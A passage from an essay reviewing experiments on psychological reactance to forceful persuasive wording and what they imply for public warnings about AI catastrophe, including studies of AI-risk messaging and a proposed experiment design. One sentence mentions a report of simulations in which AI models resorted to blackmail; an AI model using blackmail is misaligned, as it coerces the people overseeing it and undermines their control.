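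The political scientist Alexander Coppock has found much the same with arguments about policy. With Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018), he randomly assigned 3,567 members of the public and 2,169 people in influential professions to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces moved readers about half a point towards the writer's view on a seven-point scale, and an effect remained a month later. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved in the same direction by similar amounts. In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock argues that this is the usual pattern. Both sides move in the same direction after reading the same information, but people who start far apart tend to stay far apart, which can look like stubbornness.

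Frightening messages have a good record too. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples in a meta-analysis of fear appeals and found no conditions under which such appeals backfire.

These findings give reason to doubt that a plainly stated warning will make people less worried about AI. They don't rule out reactance, because Wood, Porter and Coppock mostly tested facts and reasons. A correction about crime figures gives readers information, and an opinion piece on tax gives them an argument they can accept or reject, but neither usually tells them what to do. Belief did fall in the climate experiment described earlier, where Palm and colleagues tested advice to change personal behaviour.

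Reactance could also have effects that these studies didn't measure. When Nyhan and Reifler worked with Porter and Wood to correct false claims that Trump made during the 2016 campaign, his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him didn't change. Someone who reads a forceful warning about AI might likewise raise their estimate of the danger but decide that the campaigners are bullies and refuse to sign their petition. Outside an experiment, they might also not finish reading the warning.

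Coppock's comparisons between political parties could also miss a reversal confined to people high in trait reactance, since both parties include such people.

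## What experiments show about forceful language

Most experiments on reactance concern health advice. Researchers write two versions of a message about flossing, drinking or vaccination, one more forceful than the other, and randomly assign people to read one of them. Because only the wording differs, this design is good at showing whether forcefulness irritates people. Few experiments include a group that reads nothing, so most can't detect a boomerang effect.

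### How researchers measure reactance

When a message failed, researchers often named reactance as the cause without having measured it. Reynolds-Tylus recounts in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (2019) how Brehm's view that nobody could observe reactance directly encouraged this.

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen reported two experiments, on flossing and students' drinking, that measured the perceived threat to freedom separately from the anger and negative thoughts people had in response. To measure the threat, they asked participants how far they agreed that the message "threatened my freedom to choose", "tried to make a decision for me", "tried to manipulate me" and "tried to pressure me". Participants also rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry the message made them feel, and wrote down whatever went through their minds as they read. Research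 assistants then split this text into separate thoughts, removed feelings and irrelevant remarks, and counted the thoughts that opposed the message.

Sorting thoughts is slow, and some thoughts are ambiguous. For example, "Is this claim true?" could express doubt or curiosity. Many later researchers therefore ask people to rate their own thoughts, for instance by saying how much they agree that their thoughts were mostly unfavourable.

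Dillard and Shen used their data to compare four accounts of reactance. The best fit for both flossing and drinking was what became known as the intertwined model, in which anger and counter-arguing are so mixed that they work as a single reaction. The two contributed about equally. The other accounts treated reactance as counter-arguing alone, anger alone, or both with separate effects on persuasion. In 2013 Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and also concluded that the intertwined model fitted best.

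Researchers still ask people separately whether a message threatened their freedom, because it can also annoy them for unrelated reasons, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) tested Brehm's sequence, in which the threat comes before the reaction, on 955 people. The sequence explained their answers better than the alternatives did.

Reactance scores are much more informative when compared with a baseline, as a British trial shows. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 4,013 adults to watch an animation about earthquakes, sunscreen or sugar. On a scale from 1 to 5, reactance averaged 1.56 after the earthquake video, 1.76 after the sunscreen video and 1.99 after the sugar video. The earthquake video serves as the baseline because it gave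 no advice, and its score probably reflects people who were bored or irritable anyway. The sugar video's score corresponds to an average answer of "disagree", so most viewers were not very angry even after that video.

### How much forceful wording irritates people

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), an experiment at Furman University, shows that a small change in wording can make a message seem more threatening to people's freedom. In April 2021, 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against Covid-19 saw a made-up post from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The mild version said "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." The forceful version said "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" Perceived threat to freedom averaged 3.09 out of 7 after the mild version and 3.97 after the forceful one.

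Other experiments use harsher language, and the size of the effect evidently depends on how harsh it is. Dillard and Shen's forceful text included "No other conclusion makes any sense. Stop the denial." Miller, McGregor and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, object that no real health campaign would use such language. They wrote a forceful article about organ donation in the style of newspaper coverage. It raised perceived threat much less, from 2.09 to 2.26 out of 7, and did not raise anger or counter-arguing.

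*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) pooled 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Across them, forceful wording had a correlation of .21 with anger, .17 with negative thoughts and .20 with reactance overall.

If equal numbers of people read each version, a correlation of .20 means that readers of the forceful version score about 0.41 standard deviations higher on reactance, on average. A randomly chosen reader of that version will react more strongly than a randomly chosen reader of the other about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. Forceful wording therefore irritates people, but many readers don't mind it.

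*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. It tested the links from forceful wording to perceived threat, from threat to reactance, and from reactance to persuasion, and the results broadly matched Brehm's theory. The link between reactance and persuasion was relatively weak, according to a news report, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), which describes the analysis in detail but gives the wrong title and authors for it. Results also varied widely between experiments. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

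Ma and colleagues also counted the forceful features in each message, such as commands, absolute claims, exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice. The number of features did not predict how strongly people reacted, so campaigners can't assume that removing some of them will reduce annoyance proportionally. This may be because context matters more, or because most experimenters put several features in the same message, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

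Kalny and Walter (2024), in *Tipping the Scales of Psychological Reactance*, point out that experimenters often combine commands with expressions of certainty. This is a particular problem when applying the results to AI, because catastrophe warnings tend to contain more certainty than command. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" expresses complete certainty but contains no command. Experiments that combine the two can't show how people react to certainty alone.

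### From irritation to lost persuasion

Irritated readers may still take the advice. Li and Shi found that persuasion had a correlation of −.23 with anger and −.18 with negative thoughts. To estimate how much persuasion forceful wording costs by way of reactance, we can multiply the correlations along the chain:

| Reaction | Forceful wording to reaction | Reaction to persuasion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
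| Anger | .21 | −.23 | −.048 |
| Negative thoughts | .17 | −.18 | −.031 |
| Reactance overall | .20 | −.205 (midpoint) | −.041 |

Adding the first two products would count much of the same reaction twice, so the last row is the best single estimate. A correlation of −.041 amounts to about 0.08 standard deviations, or 0.12 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. A randomly chosen reader of the mild version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version about 52% of the time. An experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

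How much a loss of 0.12 points matters depends on how well the mild version would have worked. The newspaper opinion pieces in Coppock's experiment moved readers by about half a point, so losing 0.12 would have left most of the effect. The messages about scientific consensus on climate change that Rode and colleagues analysed moved people by only about 0.14 points, so the same loss would have removed nearly all of the effect. Forceful wording could make a message backfire only if the mild version would have moved people by less than 0.12 points.

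The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that reactance causes the lost persuasion. Readers who already oppose the advice are likely to get angry at it and also to reject it, so anger and rejection would be correlated even if the anger changed nobody's mind. Miller and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked people, before showing them an article, what they would do when Britain began to treat every adult as an organ donor by default. Those who planned to opt out later reported nearly twice as much anger as those who planned to opt in, 3.45 against 1.74 out of 7. Only 49 people planned to opt out, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. To the extent that the pooled correlations reflect earlier opposition, −.041 overstates the damage.

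Multiplying the correlations also assumes that forceful wording affects persuasion only through reactance. The wording could also help by making the advice clearer or more urgent, or do further harm by making the speaker less credible. The result is an average for a single reading. The effect might be much larger than 0.12 points for someone high in trait reactance, and irritation might build up over months of bossy messages, though that is a conjecture.

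Individual experiments can produce larger effects. In the Furman experiment, forceful wording raised perceived threat by 0.94 points. Each point of threat was associated with 0.47 more reactance, and each unit of reactance with an attitude to vaccination 0.54 points less favourable. The product of these three figures is about 0.24 points out of 7, twice the pooled estimate, though its confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.48 includes that estimate. The wording was also blunter than most, and Americans were already arguing about the subject.

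### The search for a reversal

Li and Shi's analysis compared forceful messages with mild ones, so it can't show a "boomerang effect", in which a message drives people to do the opposite of what it asks. The Hong Kong Baptist University press release about the analysis, *Ditch the directives*, still says that forceful language triggers one.

*You Must Stay at Home!* (Krpan and Dolan, 2021) reports one of the few experiments with a suitable comparison group. In autumn 2020, Krpan and Dolan showed 1,969 people in Britain six recommendations about Covid-19, such as washing hands often and keeping two metres apart. Everyone chose the one they most needed to improve on. A third of them received no further appeal. Another third were politely asked to do their best and told that they were not obliged to. The rest were told that they absolutely must follow the recommendation under every circumstance.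 Three days later, Krpan and Dolan asked everyone what they had done.

| Average score | No appeal | Polite request | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to autonomy (1–7) | 2.85 | 2.91 | 4.51 |
| Anger at the message (1–7) | 2.45 | 2.34 | 3.51 |
| Intention to follow the advice (0–10) | 5.16 | 6.38 | 5.74 |
| Reported behaviour after three days (0–4) | 1.87 | 2.04 | 1.83 |

People plainly disliked the command, but it still increased their intention to follow the advice. It did so less than the polite request, which makes this a case of reduced persuasion. Without the no-appeal group in the first column, it would have been easy to conclude that commands backfire. For behaviour, the gap of 0.04 between the command and no appeal could easily be chance. The polite request did better than the command, but not significantly so after Krpan and Dolan corrected for the number of tests.

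Krpan and Dolan also estimated how much reactance reduced intentions. Compared with no appeal, the command lowered them by 0.51 points through perceived threat and by 0.38 through anger. Intentions still rose by 0.58 points overall, so something else in the command must have added about 1.5 points, most likely the instruction to act. An experiment they had run that June gave similar results, both for Covid-19 and for general health advice about diet, sleep and exercise.

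Even the people who received no appeal had read the list of recommendations, so the experiment measures only what a command adds to that information. It can't show whether the information itself had already put anyone off.

Miller and colleagues' organ donation experiment came closer to a reversal. They asked 1,350 people how firmly they intended to donate their organs, before and after reading one of four articles. Intentions fell from 6.25 to 6.14 out of 7 among people whose article combined forceful wording with the number of patients who had died waiting for a transplant. They rose from 6.23 to 6.34 among people who read equally forceful wording with the number of patients who had received one. Across the two forceful articles combined, the average intention did not change. Both changes barely reached statistical significance, and the experiment had no control group that read no article.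 Most participants were already registered donors who had answered near the top of the scale, so their answers had more room to fall than to rise.

Some researchers use "boomerang" for something weaker. In an online experiment on flu vaccination, 648 American adults read either a forceful or a milder message. The researchers, who presented the results in July 2025, defined the boomerang effect as a positive association between reactance and the intention to refuse the vaccine, and they found one. But people who had already decided against the vaccine could also have resented the message, which would produce the same association. Since everyone read a message, the association can't show that either version turned anyone against vaccination.

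Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* reports two very small experiments on dire climate messages. The first involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. The second involved 45 people online. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences that suggested the reverse, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. The researchers did this to strengthen or weaken participants' belief in a just world before measuring their scepticism.

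With about 22 people in each half, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the halves is nearly 0.6 standard deviations, about seven times the pooled effect of consensus messages. The experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, so Willer and colleagues had good reason to plan their larger replication. The experiments also concerned how dire a message was rather than how forcefully it addressed the reader, so even a successful replication would be poor evidence of reactance.

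Bilfinger and colleagues' 2026 experiment on scientists and activists is better evidence of reactance, since Climate Matters describes the participants' anger and counter-arguing as well as their sense of threat. But the experiment compared appeals to individuals with calls for new policies, so it doesn't show whether either kind makes people less concerned about the climate than no message would. Palm and colleagues found that advice about personal behaviour lowered belief in climate change, which is the closest result here to a true reversal of opinion.

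### Open attempts to persuade

A message can threaten freedom without containing a command. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then imagined being contacted by a campaign on the opposing side of that issue. They read that the campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, and that the contact was either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

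Openly persuasive contact raised perceived threat to freedom by 0.87 points on a 7-point scale in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, or about half a standard deviation. People also found it less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it, by about 0.4 points in each country. Using a chatbot raised perceived threat by only 0.19 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain.

These results are weak evidence that campaigners should hide their aims. People's willingness to take part fell only slightly, by 0.23 points in Britain and 0.18 in the United States, and the American figure could be chance. Nobody in the experiment spoke to a campaigner, so it can't show whether an open attempt to persuade would have changed fewer minds. People may resent the prospect of an argument and still find it convincing when they hear it.

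The result helps explain why some listeners feel pushed by AI warnings that ask nothing of them. They may be reacting to knowing that somebody wants to change their mind, and removing every "must" from the text wouldn't alter that. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch chose conditions in which reactance should be strong, since every participant was imagining an opponent on a subject they cared about. People with no settled opinion about AI have less to defend, so they may react less strongly.

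### What softens resistance

The obvious remedy is milder wording, such as "could", "consider" or "perhaps" instead of "must". In a 2003 experiment by Joseph Grandpre and others, adolescents who saw anti-smoking messages worded as suggestions said they were less inclined to smoke than those who saw explicit messages. Krpan and Dolan's polite request also worked better than their command. But mild wording can be vague. Miller and colleagues found that neither of their mild articles changed readers' intention to donate organs, and they suspect that readers may have found the point unclear. Krpan and Dolan's request avoided this by naming a specific action, while making clear that it was optional.

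Campaigners can also keep a direct message and end it with a reminder of choice, such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Such a reminder made students feel less threatened by a message about exercise. In a study of recycling, it helped only when the message was forceful, presumably because a mild message does little to threaten people's freedom. It had no effect in radio advertisements for organ donation. Reynolds-Tylus notes that the reminder there was under ten words, compared with more than 50 in the other studies, so listeners might hardly have noticed it.

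Another approach is to warn people before the message that it may make them feel pressured, in the hope that they will discount the feeling. Adam Richards and John Banas found in 2015 that this reduced reactance. When Richards and colleagues tested it again two years later, it failed in one study and worked in another only when the message was mild. *Freedom-prompting reactance mitigation strategies function differently across levels of trait reactance* compared the two approaches among 230 people who read a safe-sex message. For those high in trait reactance, only the warning beforehand reduced the perceived threat. This finding is useful because these people are the most likely to resist, but a sample of 230 spread over eight versions of a message is weak evidence for a general rule.

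Adding "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request reminds people that they can say no. In a French experiment from 2000, a stranger asked passers-by for bus money. 10% gave some, but the share rose to 47.5% when the stranger added that they were free to accept or refuse. Christopher Carpenter pooled 42 studies of the technique in 2013 and found that it generally works, though less well when people don't have to act at once. It might therefore help someone collect signatures for a petition on AI. There is less reason to think it would change how dangerous people think AI is, because the studies measured only whether people complied with a request.

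Offering several things to do looks more promising than praising freedom in the abstract. *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (Shen, 2015) tested messages about skin cancer on 814 people. The messages recommended either one action or a choice of two, such as wearing protective clothing or using sunscreen. Having a choice reduced reactance, especially when the wording was forceful. In a later experiment, people given five ways to save energy or water felt less threatened when they could pick those that suited them than when they had to do all five. A campaigner could likewise invite readers to write to a politician, read more about AI or come to a meeting. The message would be no less candid, because the description of the danger could stay the same.

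Giving a reason helps too, as Brehm expected. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on changes to smart thermostat settings, people who were given a reason reported less anger and fewer negative thoughts than those who weren't. The differences were about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, roughly as large as the average effect of forceful wording in Li and Shi's analysis.

Humour can increase reactance. Some people in the Furman experiment saw a vaccine post with a joke that anybody who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child needn't worry about what was in a vaccine. Those who found it funny showed less reactance, but the joke also increased reactance by about twice as much for other reasons, so the overall effect was an increase. It did not make the forceful version feel less threatening. The researchers suspect that the joke seemed flippant during a deadly pandemic. A joke in a warning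 about human extinction could also seem flippant.

A gentle messenger may not reduce reactance. Hachaturyan and colleagues made three versions of a video about sugar, narrated by a child, her mother or a doctor. They expected viewers to resist the child least, but reactance was about the same for the child (1.99), the mother (2.03) and the doctor (1.95). Viewers considered the child less expert than the doctor.

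Stories have reduced reactance in several other experiments. One explanation is that they make the intent to persuade harder to notice. Anyone who shares MIRI's view that audiences know when someone is manipulating them has a reason to be wary of relying on this. Admitting that a story is meant to persuade might remove some of the benefit, but hiding that purpose risks a worse reaction from anyone who notices.

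### From health advice to a collective danger

Health advice usually concerns things readers do themselves, often daily. Li and Shi found that the effect of forceful wording on reactance depended on how repetitive the behaviour was, and Hong Kong Baptist University explains that people resist more when a message targets their habits. Ma and colleagues left out messages that ask people to help others, such as appeals for organ donors. Catastrophe warnings seldom target readers' own habits, so the pooled figures may overstate how much reactance these warnings provoke.

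Distance may reduce the threat further. In *Mitigating the Perception of Threat to Freedom through Abstraction and Distance*, people felt less threatened by a message that restricted their choice if it seemed remote or if they were thinking about it abstractly. The study had 155 participants across 12 combinations of conditions, or about 13 people in each, so this is only weak evidence. If the finding holds, making the danger from AI feel close and concrete, as Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, could increase reactance even as it makes the message more compelling.

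People may also tolerate pressure when other people's safety is at stake. In Krpan and Dolan's June experiment, those who thought their own choices made no difference to society perceived much more threat when given a command than when given no appeal, a gap of about 2.75 points out of 7. The gap was about 1.9 among those who thought their choices mattered a great deal. It is much easier to see how one person's behaviour affects others during a pandemic than how one reader's behaviour affects whether an AI company builds superintelligence. Forceful language about AI may therefore seem justified mainly to people who already accept the danger and think they can do something about it, rather than to the audience campaigners most need to persuade.

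Another difference is that flossing has no political associations. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments on environmental appeals, with 240 and 259 participants, in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every message, whatever images came with it. If AI safety becomes clearly associated with one party, some readers will feel pushed before they read the message, and better wording will help less.

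The results on frightening content are more encouraging for people who want to warn about extinction. Li and Shi compared messages stressing the benefits of taking advice with messages stressing the harm of ignoring it. The two produced almost the same reactance, with a correlation of −.02, although fewer experiments had tested this than had tested forceful wording. The reviews of fear appeals listed by Bigsby (2022), including Tannenbaum's, found average effects of 0.08 to 0.52 standard deviations in the intended direction. Some individual experiments, including Shen's study of skin cancer, have found that fear or talk of losses increases reactance, but the averages don't suggest that frightening messages usually fail.

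Fear appeals about health nearly always include something the reader can do to be safer, such as quitting smoking. A reader frightened by a warning about AI can sign a petition, but will be in about as much danger as before. Experiments on sunscreen and cigarettes can't show whether that reader will keep worrying, look for someone to blame or decide that the warning must be exaggerated.

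## What experiments show about AI catastrophe messages

Researchers have tested warnings about AI catastrophe far less often than health advice. On average, people who received the AI warnings either became more worried or hardly changed their minds. But researchers don't seem to have measured whether people in any of these experiments felt the warning threatened their freedom, so if a warning did make people less worried, the results wouldn't show whether reactance was the cause.

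### The "Doomsday" packet

One of the most recent tests came from a study of another subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined whether people see AI differently after reading descriptions that make it sound human, such as by saying that a model "thinks". The wording made little or no difference. To check that their questions could detect a change, they gave another group a seven- or eight-page "Doomsday" packet about the dangers of AI.

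The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. One passage says "immediate, proactive measures are needed", which is urgent but doesn't tell the reader to do anything. Of the 100 Americans who received the packet, 97 passed a reading test. The researchers compared the answers those 97 gave before and after reading.

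These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there was an effect than if there was none. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the packet would change people's answers should end with odds of about 147 to 1 that it did. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence of an effect, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

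A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. The average answer fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, which is substantial for one sitting but far from a reversal of opinion. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 36.87). The evidence favoured no change on three of the other 11 measures and was inconclusive on the remaining eight.

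Hou and colleagues based these results on changes within the Doomsday group alone. This is a particular problem for the results on safety testing, because the questions changed. Before reading, people judged whether testing could eliminate flaws, stop hackers and protect people from harm. Afterwards, they judged whether it could prevent harmful uses, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Scores might be lower just because the second set of goals sounded harder to achieve.

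The rest of the experiment helps with this. Chance decided who read the Doomsday packet and who read one of four neutral packets about AI, and everyone answered the same questions. The published averages therefore allow a fairer comparison:

| Five-point measure | Change after Doomsday packet | Change after neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
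| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Agreement that humans could lose control | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

Confidence in testing rose among people who read neutral packets, so harder questions can't explain why it fell among the Doomsday readers.

The last row shows how a before-and-after design can produce a false boomerang. The statements about losing control of AI were mild before the reading, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, but afterward they included the claim that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Doomsday readers agreed slightly less with the later statements. Agreement fell much further among readers of the neutral packets, so the Doomsday packet appears to have increased concern. The difference between the groups shrinks to about 0.2 points if we count only the neutral packets about large language models, the technology behind chatbots.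 Those packets mention that nobody fully understands how such models work, which may also have worried people.

Up to 15 of the 97 participants could still have become more positive about AI's effect on society, though possibly none did. The paper reports only averages, but this limit follows from its results. The individual changes add up to −39 points, and the Bayes factor implies that their squares add up to about 69. If *x* people each rose by one point, the others must have fallen by 39 + *x* points in total, so the squares would add up to at least 39 + 2*x*. This means *x* can be at most 15. Even 15 would not establish a boomerang effect among those people, since some participants will give a different answer the second time whatever they read in between.

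### Comparisons with people who saw no warning

In a 2023 study with no comparison group, Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch people a news article or video about extinction, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears. She asked them before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*.

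Georgiadis recorded "no effect" for anyone whose estimate stayed the same or fell. This is reasonable for measuring how many people a warning persuades, but it doesn't separate people whose estimates fell from those whose estimates didn't change. Similarly, Noah Wilson reports that 52% of the people in a pilot study became moderately or much more concerned after reading a short explanation of superintelligence, but this figure doesn't show how many of the rest, if any, became less concerned.

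Georgiadis's audience was also newer to the subject than people are today. When her organisation asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction, fewer than 10% mentioned AI. Her audience may therefore have been easier to persuade than someone who has already argued about Coxon's posts.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines.

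Compared with seeing no headlines, seeing the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31, but it was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. These figures show no sign of a boomerang effect on average.

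Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test whether extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms such as deepfakes and bias, as critics of the industry often claim. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had seen existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. In the third, with 4,800 people, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. People also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

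ChatGPT rewrote the headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. The results are therefore a good guide to how people react to serious claims in restrained language, but not to how they react to warnings phrased as orders.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes a smaller experiment, conducted for a master's degree at Oxford, in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. It increased the share who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of that among people who read nothing.

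The drop in "extremely low" answers is evidence against a boomerang effect among some readers that the average would hide. If the article had led many people to dismiss the danger altogether, that answer should have become more common. But some people could still have moved from the middle of the scale to slightly below it.

Readers also found the frightening article less credible, even though it raised their estimates most. A warning can therefore make people think less of the message while still changing their minds. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful one increased it most, but not significantly more than the others. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause most.

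Johanna asks readers to treat these results with caution, because this was a first study that tested too many things at once. The study also used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful one described efforts to reduce the risk, so participants may have responded to that information rather than to the tone.

Warnings about extinction do worse when researchers ask what people would act on. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports that extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, while environmental harm scored 100 and job losses 58. This fits the ranking that Trippenbach and colleagues found in America. Neither ranking can show a boomerang effect, and focus groups, such as those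 in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), can't either.

### How experts react

People who already know a lot about AI might resist a warning more than newcomers do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and randomly assigned each one of four readings. Three were warnings: an excerpt by computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", and a vivid near-future scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk.

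Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the warnings raised it no more than the WIRED article did. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction, because 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text.

Some of the written comments sound like reactance. One expert said a reading "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking" as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books, and another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The first also objected that the argument extrapolated from computing power to human-level intelligence, and the second said there was no evidence at all. Field had asked what they found most implausible or problematic, so the question invited criticism. These comments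 can't show how many readers were angry, or whether anger changed anyone's opinion.

Another 24 people left before the final part of the survey. They may have been busy, but if some left because the reading annoyed them, the results would understate resistance.

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

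People were asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which looks large partly because people chose from broad bands and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people stayed in the same band.

How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

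| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Two of the ten experts (20%) moved down, which could be due to chance. If two people change their answers at random, both will go down one time in four. Among everyone else, 4 out of 79 moved down. If experts were equally likely to do so, at least two out of ten would move down about 9% of the time. The average fall of 4 points is also consistent with both experts dropping by a single band, which can happen when an estimate slips only from 41% to 39%.

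If the fall was real, counter-arguments are a likely cause. For example, Kestin asked whether large language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate such points. Lowering an estimate in response to such arguments would not be reactance.

Reactance is also possible. Experts have opinions to defend, and a speaker who declares in a book title that everyone will die may seem to leave no room for disagreement. But these experts had chosen to attend, and the discussion included the other side. The survey had no questions about pressure or anger. Asking people which argument had changed their minds, and whether they felt the speaker was trying to decide for them, would have helped separate the explanations. Chance seems the best explanation until a larger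 group of experts shows the same pattern.

The rise among newcomers is stronger evidence, since 9 of the 15 moved up and none moved down. Still, the event had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and anyone who walked out in irritation would be among them.

### What the experiments leave out

Researchers have applied reactance theory to AI, but mostly to the technology itself. Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, surveyed 297 people about AI applications they used. Those who thought the applications acted more autonomously felt a greater threat to their freedom. A warning might therefore direct reactance at AI instead of at the person giving the warning, because a machine that escapes human control would take away everybody's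 freedom.

No published experiment appears to vary how forcefully an AI catastrophe warning addresses its readers while keeping the claim and the evidence the same. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* comes closer than most because it varied the pictures separately from the text. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference to opinions about developing, funding or banning AI. But a picture of a killer robot makes a message more frightening without telling readers what to do, so the study doesn't test the effect of forceful language.

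Most of the existing experiments paid people to read to the end, whereas someone scrolling through a news feed can leave after the first sentence. Paying readers may exaggerate how much a warning persuades, since people it repels would normally avoid it. It could also exaggerate their irritation, because they had to keep reading something they disliked. Harvard's audience came willingly, but 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023.

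Participants in the studies by Georgiadis, by Hou and colleagues, and by Hoes and Gilardi all came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory summary warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, which reduces this problem.

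People may also give the answer they think researchers want, since anyone who reads a warning between two identical questions about danger can guess its purpose. This would hide a boomerang effect. But someone who resents being steered may deliberately give the opposite answer, which would look like a boomerang effect. Both problems are worse when the second question comes minutes after the warning, as it did in these studies, and nobody checked whether participants were still worried a month later.

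An experiment on climate advertisements shows how to avoid some of these weaknesses. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a test on 350,000 Facebook users, who were free to scroll past. When asked, people said they preferred gentle, polite messages, but urgent advertisements that told them what to do got more clicks. This shows only that the polite advertisements were less persuasive, although one of the researchers concluded that "asking nicely backfires". Counting clicks also misses the people who were annoyed at being told what to do. Still, the test shows that people's stated dislike of forceful wording is a poor guide to what they will do.

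### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare forceful warnings with both a mild warning and no warning. It would also separate orders from attempts to close the debate, since these threaten different freedoms. The researcher would randomly assign people to five equal groups. One would read an article of the same length on an unrelated subject, such as the history of lighthouses. The other four would read the same warning, from the same named scientist, built around a checkable fact: in a 2023 survey, more than a third of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only the ending would differ:

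| | Leaves the question open | Closes the debate |
|---|---|---|
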